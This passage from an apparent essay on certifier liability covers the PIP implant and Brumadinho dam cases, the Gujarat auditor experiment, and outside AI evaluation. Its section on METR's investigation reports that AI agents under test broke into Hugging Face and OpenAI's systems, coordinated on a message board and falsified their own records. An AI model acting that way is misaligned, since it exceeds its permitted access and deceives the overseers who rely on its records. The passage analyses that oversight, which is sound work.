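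The evidence against TÜV was in PIP's purchasing records. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, criminal investigators found that PIP's purchases of Nusil gel fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought none, yet it made about 20,000 silicone implants. It deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but never falsified the entries for Nusil, so anyone who compared gel bought with implants made could have seen the gap. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department during their visits between November 2004 and February 2009, and some told the investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit.

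TÜV replied that the comparison was harder than it sounds because PIP bought many materials for several kinds of implant, and the auditors would have had to separate out the right gel and allow for stocks from earlier years. It also argued that until late 2009 PIP's implants had ruptured at a rate of around 0.04%, about average for the industry. TÜV Rheinland's *Information über Entscheidung in Berufungsverfahren in Paris, Frankreich* adds that uncovering fraud is not a notified body's job. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was convicted of defrauding TÜV, among others.

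### What the certifier had to look for

Elisabeth Schmitt had PIP implants fitted in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German courts asked the EU's highest court what the medical devices directive required of a notified body.

In *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court also held that certification exists to protect patients. The barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that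 the court left national courts to decide whether patients could sue.

Schmitt lost in Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof. In *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), the court accepted the lower court's finding that TÜV had not breached its duties, and left open whether a certifier could ever owe a patient damages.

The Bundesgerichtshof answered that question three years later in *VII ZR 151/18* (2020), in which a health insurer claimed €50,287 for operations on 26 women. The judges rejected the insurer's argument that the contract between PIP and TÜV covered the women. PIP had bought the certification to get its implants onto the market, and the patients did not know that TÜV was involved. But the judges allowed a claim in tort, the part of the law that covers wrongs outside a contract. They reasoned that the rules on notified bodies exist to protect individual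 patients, and that a government agency doing the same job could be liable for its mistakes.

They also wanted to correct the certifier's incentives. A certifier that is too strict risks a claim from the manufacturer, and without a claim by patients it risks nothing by being too lax. Suppose a certifier thinks there is a 10% chance that an implant is dangerous, and would owe the manufacturer €1 million for wrongly refusing a certificate. The expected cost of refusing is 90% of €1 million, or €900,000. Approval costs nothing if only the manufacturer can sue. If injured patients can also sue and would win damages of D, the expected cost of approval is 0.1 × D, and refusal is cheaper once

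D > €9 million

The rating agencies had the opposite problem, since investors sued them only for grades that were too high.

The court sent the case back to Nuremberg without deciding whether TÜV had been careless, because the lower courts had never examined the insurer's allegations, all of which TÜV disputed.

### Ten years of French rulings

The Toulon court had already ordered TÜV in 2013 to pay €3,000 to each of the women who sued. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015. According to a government answer on the French National Assembly's website, the Cour de cassation annulled that ruling in October 2018 because the Aix judges had not asked whether PIP's accounts would have revealed the fraud.

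French appeal courts then reached different conclusions within a few months. In January 2021 the Versailles court ruled for TÜV. In February the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021), deciding a separate group of claims, held TÜV liable, admitting the claims of 13,456 women and rejecting 6,205. In May the Paris Cour d'appel (2021) also held TÜV liable, but only for a period starting in September 2006. It set provisional payments of €3,000 or €6,000 for distress and anxiety, depending on what each woman had asked for and when she had joined the case.

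The Cour de cassation settled the question of fault on May 25, 2023. It held that the missing gel purchases were an obvious anomaly and should have led to an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud. It also held TÜV's French subsidiary, which had taken part in the audits, liable. The court threw out the Versailles ruling and the Paris time limit. It also overturned part of the Aix ruling, which had made TÜV pay for implants sold from April 2001 even though the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors could not have spotted it before November 2004. An appeal court in Lyon must now decide which women TÜV has to compensate and for what. In its latest decisions, in January and June 2024, the Cour de cassation again accepted that the certifier could be liable (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*).

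French and German law are closer than these results suggest, since both now accept that a patient can sue a notified body. Schmitt lost because the German courts found nothing that should have made TÜV suspicious. The French courts had the results of a criminal investigation, including statements by the auditors. As in the BDO case, the claimants in France depended on evidence that someone with legal powers had collected.

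The French ruling leaves certifiers with an awkward incentive not to look at purchasing records. Under *Schmitt*, a certifier need not read these records until it has grounds for suspicion, and in this case the grounds were in the records themselves. TÜV was at fault partly because its auditors had looked at them and missed the problem, so a certifier that never opened them might have had a better defence.

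Provisional payments of €3,000 to all 400,000 women would total €1.2 billion, but most of them have not sued in France. At the time of the 2023 rulings, thirteen years after the fraud was discovered, TÜV's lawyer said that thousands of individual medical assessments of claimants were still under way.

### Surprise visits and counted gel

The EU started tightening its rules before the court cases had ended. In 2013 the European Commission set stricter conditions for authorising notified bodies and recommended that they make unannounced visits. A new medical devices regulation, adopted in 2017 and fully in effect since May 2021, requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years, test samples of its products and carry liability insurance. For the riskiest devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials a manufacturer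 bought matches the number of devices it made, a comparison that would have exposed PIP. Prescrire, a French medical journal, warned that the stronger powers would take several years to have an effect.

The Commission has proposed largely abolishing the unannounced visits, according to *Medizinprodukte*, a July 2026 statement by TÜV-Verband, the German certifiers' trade association. The association says that safety defects would then often come to light only after somebody had been hurt. Its members sell these inspections, and it also raises concerns about their finances in the statement, but PIP is a good example of the danger it describes.

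### The declaration for Dam I

The certifier of Dam I in Brumadinho, Brazil, had calculated the danger itself, whereas PIP had deceived its certifier. The dam held back tailings, a mud-like waste, from an iron ore mine owned by Vale. It collapsed on January 25, 2019, releasing nearly 10 million cubic metres of tailings that buried the mine's offices and canteen within minutes. The collapse killed 270 people. Their families count 272 because two of the women were pregnant.

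Brazilian law required an outside engineer to declare the dam stable, and without that declaration Vale would have had to stop work around it. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German company separate from TÜV Rheinland, signed declarations in June and September 2018. Engineers measure a dam's stability by its factor of safety:

F = strength available / strength needed

A dam is about to fail when its factor of safety, F, is 1. TÜV SÜD calculated 1.09 for the case in which wet tailings are loaded too quickly for the water to drain out, which can make them suddenly behave like a liquid. The usual minimum for that case is 1.3, which allows for errors in estimating the strength of material that nobody can see. If the tailings were 10% weaker than the engineers thought, a dam at 1.3 would still be at 1.17, but one at 1.09 would drop to 0.98 and fail.

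Brazil's engineering standard at the time left the minimum safety factor for this case to the engineer's judgment. TÜV SÜD accepted 1.05 and has since maintained that its declarations complied with the law. But experts Vale consulted in 2017 had recommended 1.3, and the Brazilian regulator made that figure compulsory a few weeks after the collapse.

TÜV SÜD's own engineers had also been working to 1.3. In May 2018 one of them, Makoto Namba, wrote to colleagues that the dam would probably not reach that figure and that, strictly speaking, they could not sign. He predicted that Vale would, as always, push them against the wall and ask whether they would sign anyway. After the collapse, Namba told police that a Vale manager had asked him that question and that he took it as a threat to the contract. Prosecutors say Vale gave the work to TÜV SÜD after another engineering firm, Tractebel, refused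 to certify the dam on the weaker criterion, which is the kind of shopping around that Kraakman warned about.

The prospect of a collapse evidently did not deter TÜV SÜD from signing, even though a collapse would almost certainly have exposed the faulty certification. But an engineer cannot work out a dam's chance of failing in a given year from a safety factor of 1.09 alone, and Dam I had stood for more than four decades. If the engineers thought the chance was one in a hundred, even an enormous penalty would have looked remote next to a contract they could lose that month. The workers who ate below the dam had only the assurance that it was "stable", but an inspector with access to the calculations could have objected to the 1.09 before anyone died.

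### Who has paid for Brumadinho

In January 2020, state prosecutors charged 11 people from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD with homicide, and both companies with environmental crimes. The defendants deny wrongdoing. After a long dispute over which courts had jurisdiction, federal prosecutors brought the charges again in January 2023. An appeal court dropped the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, in March 2024, and prosecutors appealed. The federal court in Belo Horizonte scheduled evidence hearings from February 2026 to May 2027. The judge will decide whether to send the defendants to a jury only after those hearings, so a verdict is unlikely before 2027.

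Most of the money so far has come from Vale. In February 2021 it agreed to pay 37.7 billion reais, about $7 billion at the time, in a settlement with the state of Minas Gerais and public prosecutors. In 2023 it paid $55.9 million to settle a suit in which the SEC accused it of misleading investors about the safety of its dams and obtaining fraudulent stability declarations.

The town of Brumadinho and relatives of the dead have sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, where the parent company has its headquarters and its assets. The court held its first hearing in September 2021, and more than a thousand other claimants have since joined the litigation. By the start of 2025, six years after the collapse, the court had not ruled on TÜV SÜD's liability. TÜV SÜD says that Vale, as the operator, was responsible for the dam.

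### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses notified bodies for some high-risk AI systems. The high-risk category covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It also covers a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and biometric identification.

Developers certify most systems on the list of sensitive uses themselves, without a notified body. The main exception is biometrics, where an outside assessment is required if the developer has not fully applied recognised technical standards. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's existing procedure, so an AI system that reads X-rays would normally go to a notified body for medical devices.

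Article 31 requires notified bodies to be independent of the developer they assess, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its staff may help design, market or use high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy that would compromise their independence. Similar rules for auditors would have kept Andersen from consulting for Enron, but the developer still chooses and pays the notified body, as PIP did with its certifier. Notified bodies must also keep what they learn confidential and have staff who can judge the work of any subcontractor.

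The same article requires "appropriate" liability insurance, unless the member state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. Without insurance, a small certifier could be judgment-proof, with too little money to pay the damages a court awards. But the Act does not set an amount. A €5 million policy would cover TÜV's provisional payments of €3,000 each to fewer than 1,700 women.

When a notified body does assess an AI system under the Act's own procedure, it can see the technical documentation and the training and testing data. If it is not satisfied with the developer's tests, it must run its own. It can ask for the trained model only after other reasonable methods have failed. It must audit the developer's quality system periodically, but the Act, unlike the medical devices regulation, does not require surprise visits.

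The Act also does not specify whether someone injured by a badly certified system can sue the notified body. National courts will probably have to decide, as they did after *Schmitt*. The German court's reasoning should apply fairly well to such claims, since one of the Act's stated purposes is to protect health and safety, but it would be harder to apply to someone who lost a job or a loan because of a biased system.

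The rules for authorising notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but the requirements those bodies are supposed to check do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

Medical AI may end up more lightly regulated. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the medical devices reform on December 3, 2026. The TÜV-Verband objected the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could put patients at risk.

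Notified bodies do not certify general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's separate rules for these models, and a code of practice covers their outside evaluation. A hospital that buys a certified diagnostic system built on such a model therefore has a notified body's certificate for the system but not for the model.

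## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses, pays and checks auditors

In nearly all the cases so far, the company under examination chose the certifier and paid the fee. In 2009 the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, let four economists stop about half of a group of factories from choosing and paying their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results over the next two years. A second team measured pollution at the same chimneys and drains soon after the auditors did, so the researchers could see how often the auditors' reports were false.

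### Readings just under the limit

Gujarat's audits began after farmers sued the state in 1995 for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting plants to have an outside audit every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the air and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

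The rules were strict on paper. The board recertified auditors every two years and could decertify any who filed false reports. An audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row, and a plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

But the plants hired and paid the auditors. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800) for a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, but plants that reported a payment had paid 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Industry lost a court case to have the audits scrapped on the grounds that the board ignored them.

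The false readings clustered just below the legal limit, which was 150 milligrams per cubic metre for dust from boiler chimneys. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% above it. The second team found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

The second team's readings did not cluster just under the limit, as they would have if plants were cleaning up only as much as the law requires, or if a friendly regulator had set the limit where most plants already were. Neither can therefore explain the clustering in the auditors' reports. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. They also reported fewer very low dust readings than the second team found, presumably because it was cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure a clean chimney.

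### Four changes at 233 plants

The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to a new system and left the other 240 with the old one.

Under the new system, each plant had to use an auditor chosen at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small margin. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not audit this class of plant, visited unannounced to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that 20% of their readings would be checked, but not which ones.

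In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. To score an auditor, the researchers subtracted the second team's reading from each of the auditor's, divided by the standard deviation for that pollutant (a measure of how widely readings vary), and averaged the results. An auditor who reported 140 where the second team found 200, for a pollutant with a standard deviation of 100, would score −0.6 on that reading. One such gap proves little because a plant's emissions change from day to day, but averaging tends to cancel out chance differences and reveal a habit of reporting low.

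### Honest reports and cleaner water

Late in the second year, the second team also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system, so that researchers could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of dust readings as just under the limit, while the second team found 14% in that range.

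Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants under the new system than at their ordinary clients. The improvement therefore cannot have come only from better auditors joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research centre the economists belong to, puts the overall reduction at 28%.

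The pollution result is less secure than the one on false reports. It depends a good deal on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. It was the dirtiest plants that cleaned up, probably because the board saved its worst penalties for them. When its own inspectors found a reading above ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor.

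Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit under either system, and the researchers suspect that the dirtiest were among them. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and leave out some cleanup costs.

### Which part did the work

Every plant under the new system got all of the changes, and there were too few plants to test each change separately. There is weaker evidence about two of the individual changes.

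Reported pollution under the new system had been falling from season to season, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, with no such jump under the old system. The bonus probably made auditors more honest, provided that nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. The rechecks may also have had their own effect. Auditors did not expect them at plants under the old system, and after the second team visited one of those plants, its auditor reported more accurately on plants under that system.

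Higher pay probably did little by itself. Doing a real audit cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than selling a report without measuring anything, and brought in 21,000 more, so real audits were on average slightly less profitable. The researchers expect that, without checks, auditors would have kept the extra money or passed it back to their clients.

No data isolate the effect of random assignment or of the central fund. The argument for them is that auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency as long as plants choose them, even if someone rechecks the readings, and that random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements. This argument is persuasive, but a regulator that adopts only some parts of the reform cannot assume it will get the same results.

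### Rechecking one report in five

Suppose an auditor files ten false reports a year, and each has a 1% chance of coming to light by itself. The chance that at least one does is about 10%. If a second team rechecks a random fifth of all reports and always recognises a false one, that chance rises to about 89%. In general, if r is the share of reports rechecked, d the chance that a recheck exposes a false report, and n the number of false reports, the chance of discovery through rechecks is

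P = 1 − (1 − rd)ⁿ

If a recheck exposes only half of the false reports it covers, the chance of exposing at least one of ten false reports falls to 65%. The chance of exposing a single false report is 20% with perfect rechecks and 10% with these weaker ones. At 20%, the evaluator with $2 million to gain and $10 million to lose would only break even, on average, by lying.

Each further false report also adds less to the chance of being caught. With perfect rechecks, the first adds 20 percentage points and the tenth adds fewer than three. If the penalty is the same for one false report as for ten, an auditor who has already filed nine has little reason to stop. Gujarat's bonus reduced this problem because it depended on average accuracy, so every false reading could cost the auditor money.

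### What the regulator kept

The board's leadership approved the reform in 2012, but the audits were court-ordered, and the High Court did not agree to the changes until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a set fee. J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, said the new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work. But by 2019, according to 3ie, officials were still only reading the reports, and nobody was returning to the plants to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie thought that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain this.

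The board was still using the random draw for the 2020–21 audits, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020). CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national auditor, examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 and found air readings that did not match those from the board's own inspections or from automatic monitors. Only six of the reports calculated the total pollution a plant emitted. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts.

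The mismatched readings may have been reported honestly, since emissions vary, but routine rechecks would help to show whether they were. The experiment never tested a system without rechecks, so its 80% reduction in false reports is weak evidence about the system Gujarat now has.

No one seems to have run a second trial of the audit reform. Three of the four economists later tested a different reform in Surat, a market in pollution permits that used instruments to send live readings from the chimneys. Plants in that market cut their emissions by 20 to 30% compared with plants outside it.

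In Odisha, a circular from the state pollution board, OSPCB (2017), offered to exempt some factories from routine inspection if they submitted an audit by someone the board had picked at random and paid. Andhra Pradesh also studied the scheme, but 3ie reports that neither state put any changes into practice.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) then issued national audit rules that require random assignment. The government can bar auditors who falsify data, but the rules leave fees to later guidelines and do not provide for routine rechecks. Two clauses also mention audits assigned by the company itself, which could let the old arrangement continue. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

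### Measuring an AI model twice

Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to the plant and the board, not to the public. Their reporting became more honest even though investors and customers did not read the results. The studies of PCAOB inspections could not separate the effect of confidential review from that of publication. The Gujarat result suggests that secret AI tests can also be kept honest, provided that someone can repeat them.

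Repeating a pollution reading is fairly cheap. The engineering colleges sampled the same outlet with standard equipment and needed no confidential information. To repeat an AI evaluation, a second team needs the same model version, safety filters, tools, questions and scoring rules. The developer may change the model within weeks, so it would have to keep a frozen copy. Sharing the questions with a second team also increases the number of people who could leak them.

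Private auditors appointed by a public body may also need security clearances where the evidence is sensitive, according to *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024). The paper says such appointments are likely to reduce conflicts of interest but cause delays. A conflict could remain if the auditor also sells the developer other services.

AI models, like factories, give slightly different results each time they are tested. If one team finds that a model completes 12 of 50 dangerous tasks and another finds 15, chance could easily account for the gap, but a result of 35 would need explaining. An easier check is to have the second team rescore the saved record of the first test. This would catch careless scoring but not a record the evaluator had invented, as BF Borgers invented its planning meetings.

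A recheck also adds less if both teams rely on similar AI systems to do the testing. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that an auditor built on the same model as the system it audits is likely to share its blind spots. The same applies to two evaluators. If the first misses a danger with probability a and the second with probability b, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

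ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

With a and b both at 10%, that chance is 1% if the misses are unrelated, but 5.5% if their correlation is 0.5.

Random assignment needs a pool of competent auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, but a test of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons might have only two or three qualified evaluators. A new evaluator also has to learn how the developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when getting to know a client is expensive, as it is in financial auditing.

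Paying evaluators from a common fund looks easier to copy. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours either such a fund or a regulator that chooses the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls only for payment that does not depend on the result. A flat fee meets that condition, but a developer that dislikes the result can still hire someone else next time, which is how Gujarat's plants got the reports they wanted.

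Even an honest report may change nothing if only the developer reads it. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's board had cut off utilities to about one in ten of the plants in the study, so their owners had good reason to care what an honest auditor would tell the board.

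## What outside AI evaluators answer for today

AI developers choose their own evaluators, much as Gujarat's factories used to choose their auditors, and nobody needs a licence to test a model. METR, a nonprofit research group in California, measures what AI systems can do without human help and investigates how they misbehave. Apollo Research, in London, looks for signs that models deceive the people supervising them. Security firms such as Irregular test how well models can hack. Accounting firms and certification companies mostly examine a developer's procedures rather than its models. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments.

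### Fees, access and permission to publish

Security and accounting firms normally charge the developer they examine. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from companies for its independent assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. Taxpayers fund the government institutes. METR and the institutes therefore don't risk losing fees, but they generally need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, and a developer that dislikes the result can cooperate less next time.

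A US government evaluator also faces little risk of liability. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' carelessness but excludes claims of misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), home buyers had relied on a careless federal appraisal, and the Supreme Court held that the exclusion covered honest mistakes as well as lies. Britain's institute said when it opened in 2023 that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe", so its test results are not meant to be certificates.

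Evaluators' right to publish varies from job to job. In May 2025 Anthropic published Apollo's advice not to release an early version of its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released a later version, so the advice did the company little harm. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 that August, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR said this condition applied to none of the other reports on its website.

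Contracts between evaluators and developers are usually private. Outsiders can seldom tell whether an evaluator has capped what it would owe the developer for a mistake, as consultants often do, or whether the developer has promised to cover claims that others bring against the evaluator.

### What METR could see at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no fee but used free OpenAI model credits that it valued at about $400,000.

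OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part and whether they concealed what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the question about whether the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were. It also did not cover the days after July 13, when agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

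METR thinks a full investigation should cover much of this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's remedies would reliably work. METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months.

OpenAI had cut off access to the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, so METR could not question it. METR also could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request records. OpenAI selected about 280 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and gave them to METR during the first visit, which was meant to be the only one. METR could not tell how much of the attack the transcripts covered.

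METR discovered that its transcripts were incomplete when it checked 100 random messages from the improvised message board the agents had used to communicate. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, but METR could find the agent that wrote the message in its transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that roughly 30% came from agents in the transcripts. It later collected a much larger set of transcripts and invited METR back for a third visit. METR estimated that the new set held a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

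This was good audit work. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, METR would have described an attack using a minority of the evidence, selected by the company under investigation, although its first draft warned that it could not draw confident conclusions. But METR got the rest of the evidence because OpenAI decided to provide it, whereas a PCAOB inspector can choose which audits to inspect, and the firm has to produce the papers.

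The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had used stolen credentials and a misleading description to submit malicious code. METR caught no outright lies but was not confident it would have noticed them.

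METR relied on OpenAI for some facts. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, that it had wiped an earlier message board on July 6, and that METR was missing no critical steps from the ten days before that. Financial auditors also rely on statements from management, which they get in a signed letter. METR instead told readers which claims came from OpenAI.

The raw evidence seems to have stayed at OpenAI. METR wrote parts of the report elsewhere and could not confirm one detail because its staff had left OpenAI's premises. An audit firm, by contrast, has to keep its own working papers for inspectors. Anyone wanting to re-examine METR's work would probably need OpenAI's permission or a court order.

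### What METR could publish

OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could give a general description of the work's scope and terms. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, which gave it a say over nearly everything METR had learned. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations in the public one. OpenAI also cut some details of how its main model was trained. It commented on emphasis and tone as well as facts, and METR made changes in response.

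METR negotiated a useful safeguard, a statement on the report's cover that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is the closest the report comes to an auditor's clean opinion. Readers cannot see the redacted text, so they have only METR's word that the statement is true.

Review by the developer can also bias a report without anyone being dishonest. Suppose a draft contains ten mistakes, five that make the developer look worse and five that make it look better. The developer's staff have an incentive to point out the first kind. If they catch four of these and only one of the others, the published report will contain one mistake that hurts the developer and four that help it. Audited companies have the same incentive when they argue with their auditors, but an inspector may later read the audit file.

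### What METR would have lost by being wrong

Anyone who lost money by relying on METR's report would have a weak claim for negligence. METR published it free for everyone, without a particular reader or transaction in mind, so the claim would probably fail under section 552 and would certainly fail under New York's near-privity rule. A court might also treat METR's conclusions as protected opinion, a defence that has worked for rating agencies addressing the general public.

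METR had no licence to lose either. With damages and the licence close to zero, the condition under which a dishonest opinion pays shrinks to

G > pR

Here G is the value of staying on good terms with the developer, and R is the harm to METR from a damaged reputation. R is large, since a nonprofit evaluator has little besides its credibility to offer donors and governments. But p, the chance of discovery, depends mostly on evidence that OpenAI controls. Hugging Face has its own records, and lawsuits might uncover more. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions a class action against OpenAI over the attack, in which the court could order OpenAI to produce the transcripts.

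METR could also lose access by reporting accurate findings that a company dislikes. In a footnote, METR says that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its conclusions. METR still published unflattering findings, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that dozens had learned to falsify parts of their own records.

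In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader still objected that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite METR again. The same reader praised METR's work and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had at least let METR come back twice for more data.

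Auditors and rating agencies are paid by their clients and METR was not, so the comparison with other industries is too harsh. But an audit client cannot edit the auditor's opinion, and crash investigators do not need an airline's invitation to investigate.

### Standards that evaluators and developers can adopt

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that includes METR, published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. If evaluators jointly refuse to work under weaker conditions, a developer will find it harder to hire one that accepts them. But the standard is voluntary, and an evaluator that breaks it risks only the disapproval of its peers and readers.

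Certification is more formal. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and what records it keeps. A certification company audits these arrangements and issues a certificate, typically valid for three years with annual checks. Anthropic received one in January 2025 from Schellman, an American assessment firm.

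A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets competence and impartiality requirements for companies that do this certification. An accreditation body checks that a company meets them, can watch its auditors at work, and can suspend or withdraw its accreditation. The general rules for certifiers of management systems also bar them from advising a client on the system they certify, and require them to have insurance or reserves to cover their liabilities.

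These safeguards are respectable, and stronger than those Gujarat's auditors worked under. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the developer's management system, and PIP's quality system passed TÜV's audits throughout the fraud. A developer that faithfully followed an excellent written procedure for biological risks would keep its certificate even if its tests were too easy to reveal a dangerous model. A certifier that lost its accreditation could also go on selling unaccredited certificates to customers willing to accept them.

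### What the accountant signs

A certified public accountant (CPA) can lose a state licence, so an accountant risks more by signing a report than most others in this field do. CPAs already sign SOC 2 reports, which companies give to business customers who want to know whether their data is safe. According to *A new frontier*, in the Journal of Accountancy, these reports cover the security, availability and processing integrity of a company's systems, and the confidentiality and privacy of the information in them.

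The company's managers describe the system and assert that its controls meet the criteria. The CPA firm tests the controls and signs an opinion on whether the managers are right. A SOC 2 report restricts its use mainly to customers and others who know enough about the system to understand it. That should help a misled customer under section 552, because the accountant knew what group the report was for. The shorter SOC 3 report is for general use, and someone who reads it on a website is more like the lenders who saw Touche's balance sheet.

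In the autumn of 2026, the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, and a start-up called AIUC announced an offering for AI agents that Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes as a SOC 2 examination paired with certification under AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. The standard involves technical tests of the agents and retesting every quarter. Frequent retesting makes sense because developers often change their models.

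The CPA signs the SOC 2 opinion, which covers passwords, backups and access to data. AIUC-1 certification is a separate product, and the accountant's licence does not cover it merely because the two come together. A CPA can extend a SOC 2 opinion to additional criteria, but the opinion must name them. A customer who receives both documents could easily conclude, mistakenly, that a licensed accountant has vouched for how an AI agent behaves.

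The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has another incentive to test properly, because it also arranges insurance for AI agents. Whoever insures a certified agent loses money if the tests were too lenient. Few certifiers have a stake like that. However, this incentive applies only to damage that customers insure against. A policy for a customer-service agent, for example, will not pay for a biological attack.

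Nobody inspects SOC 2 work the way the PCAOB inspects audits of listed companies. The main outside check is the AICPA's peer review programme, in which another accounting firm reviews the firm's work, normally every three years. Reviewers must sample SOC 2 reports, among other kinds of work, but Andersen passed its reviews under the profession's earlier system.

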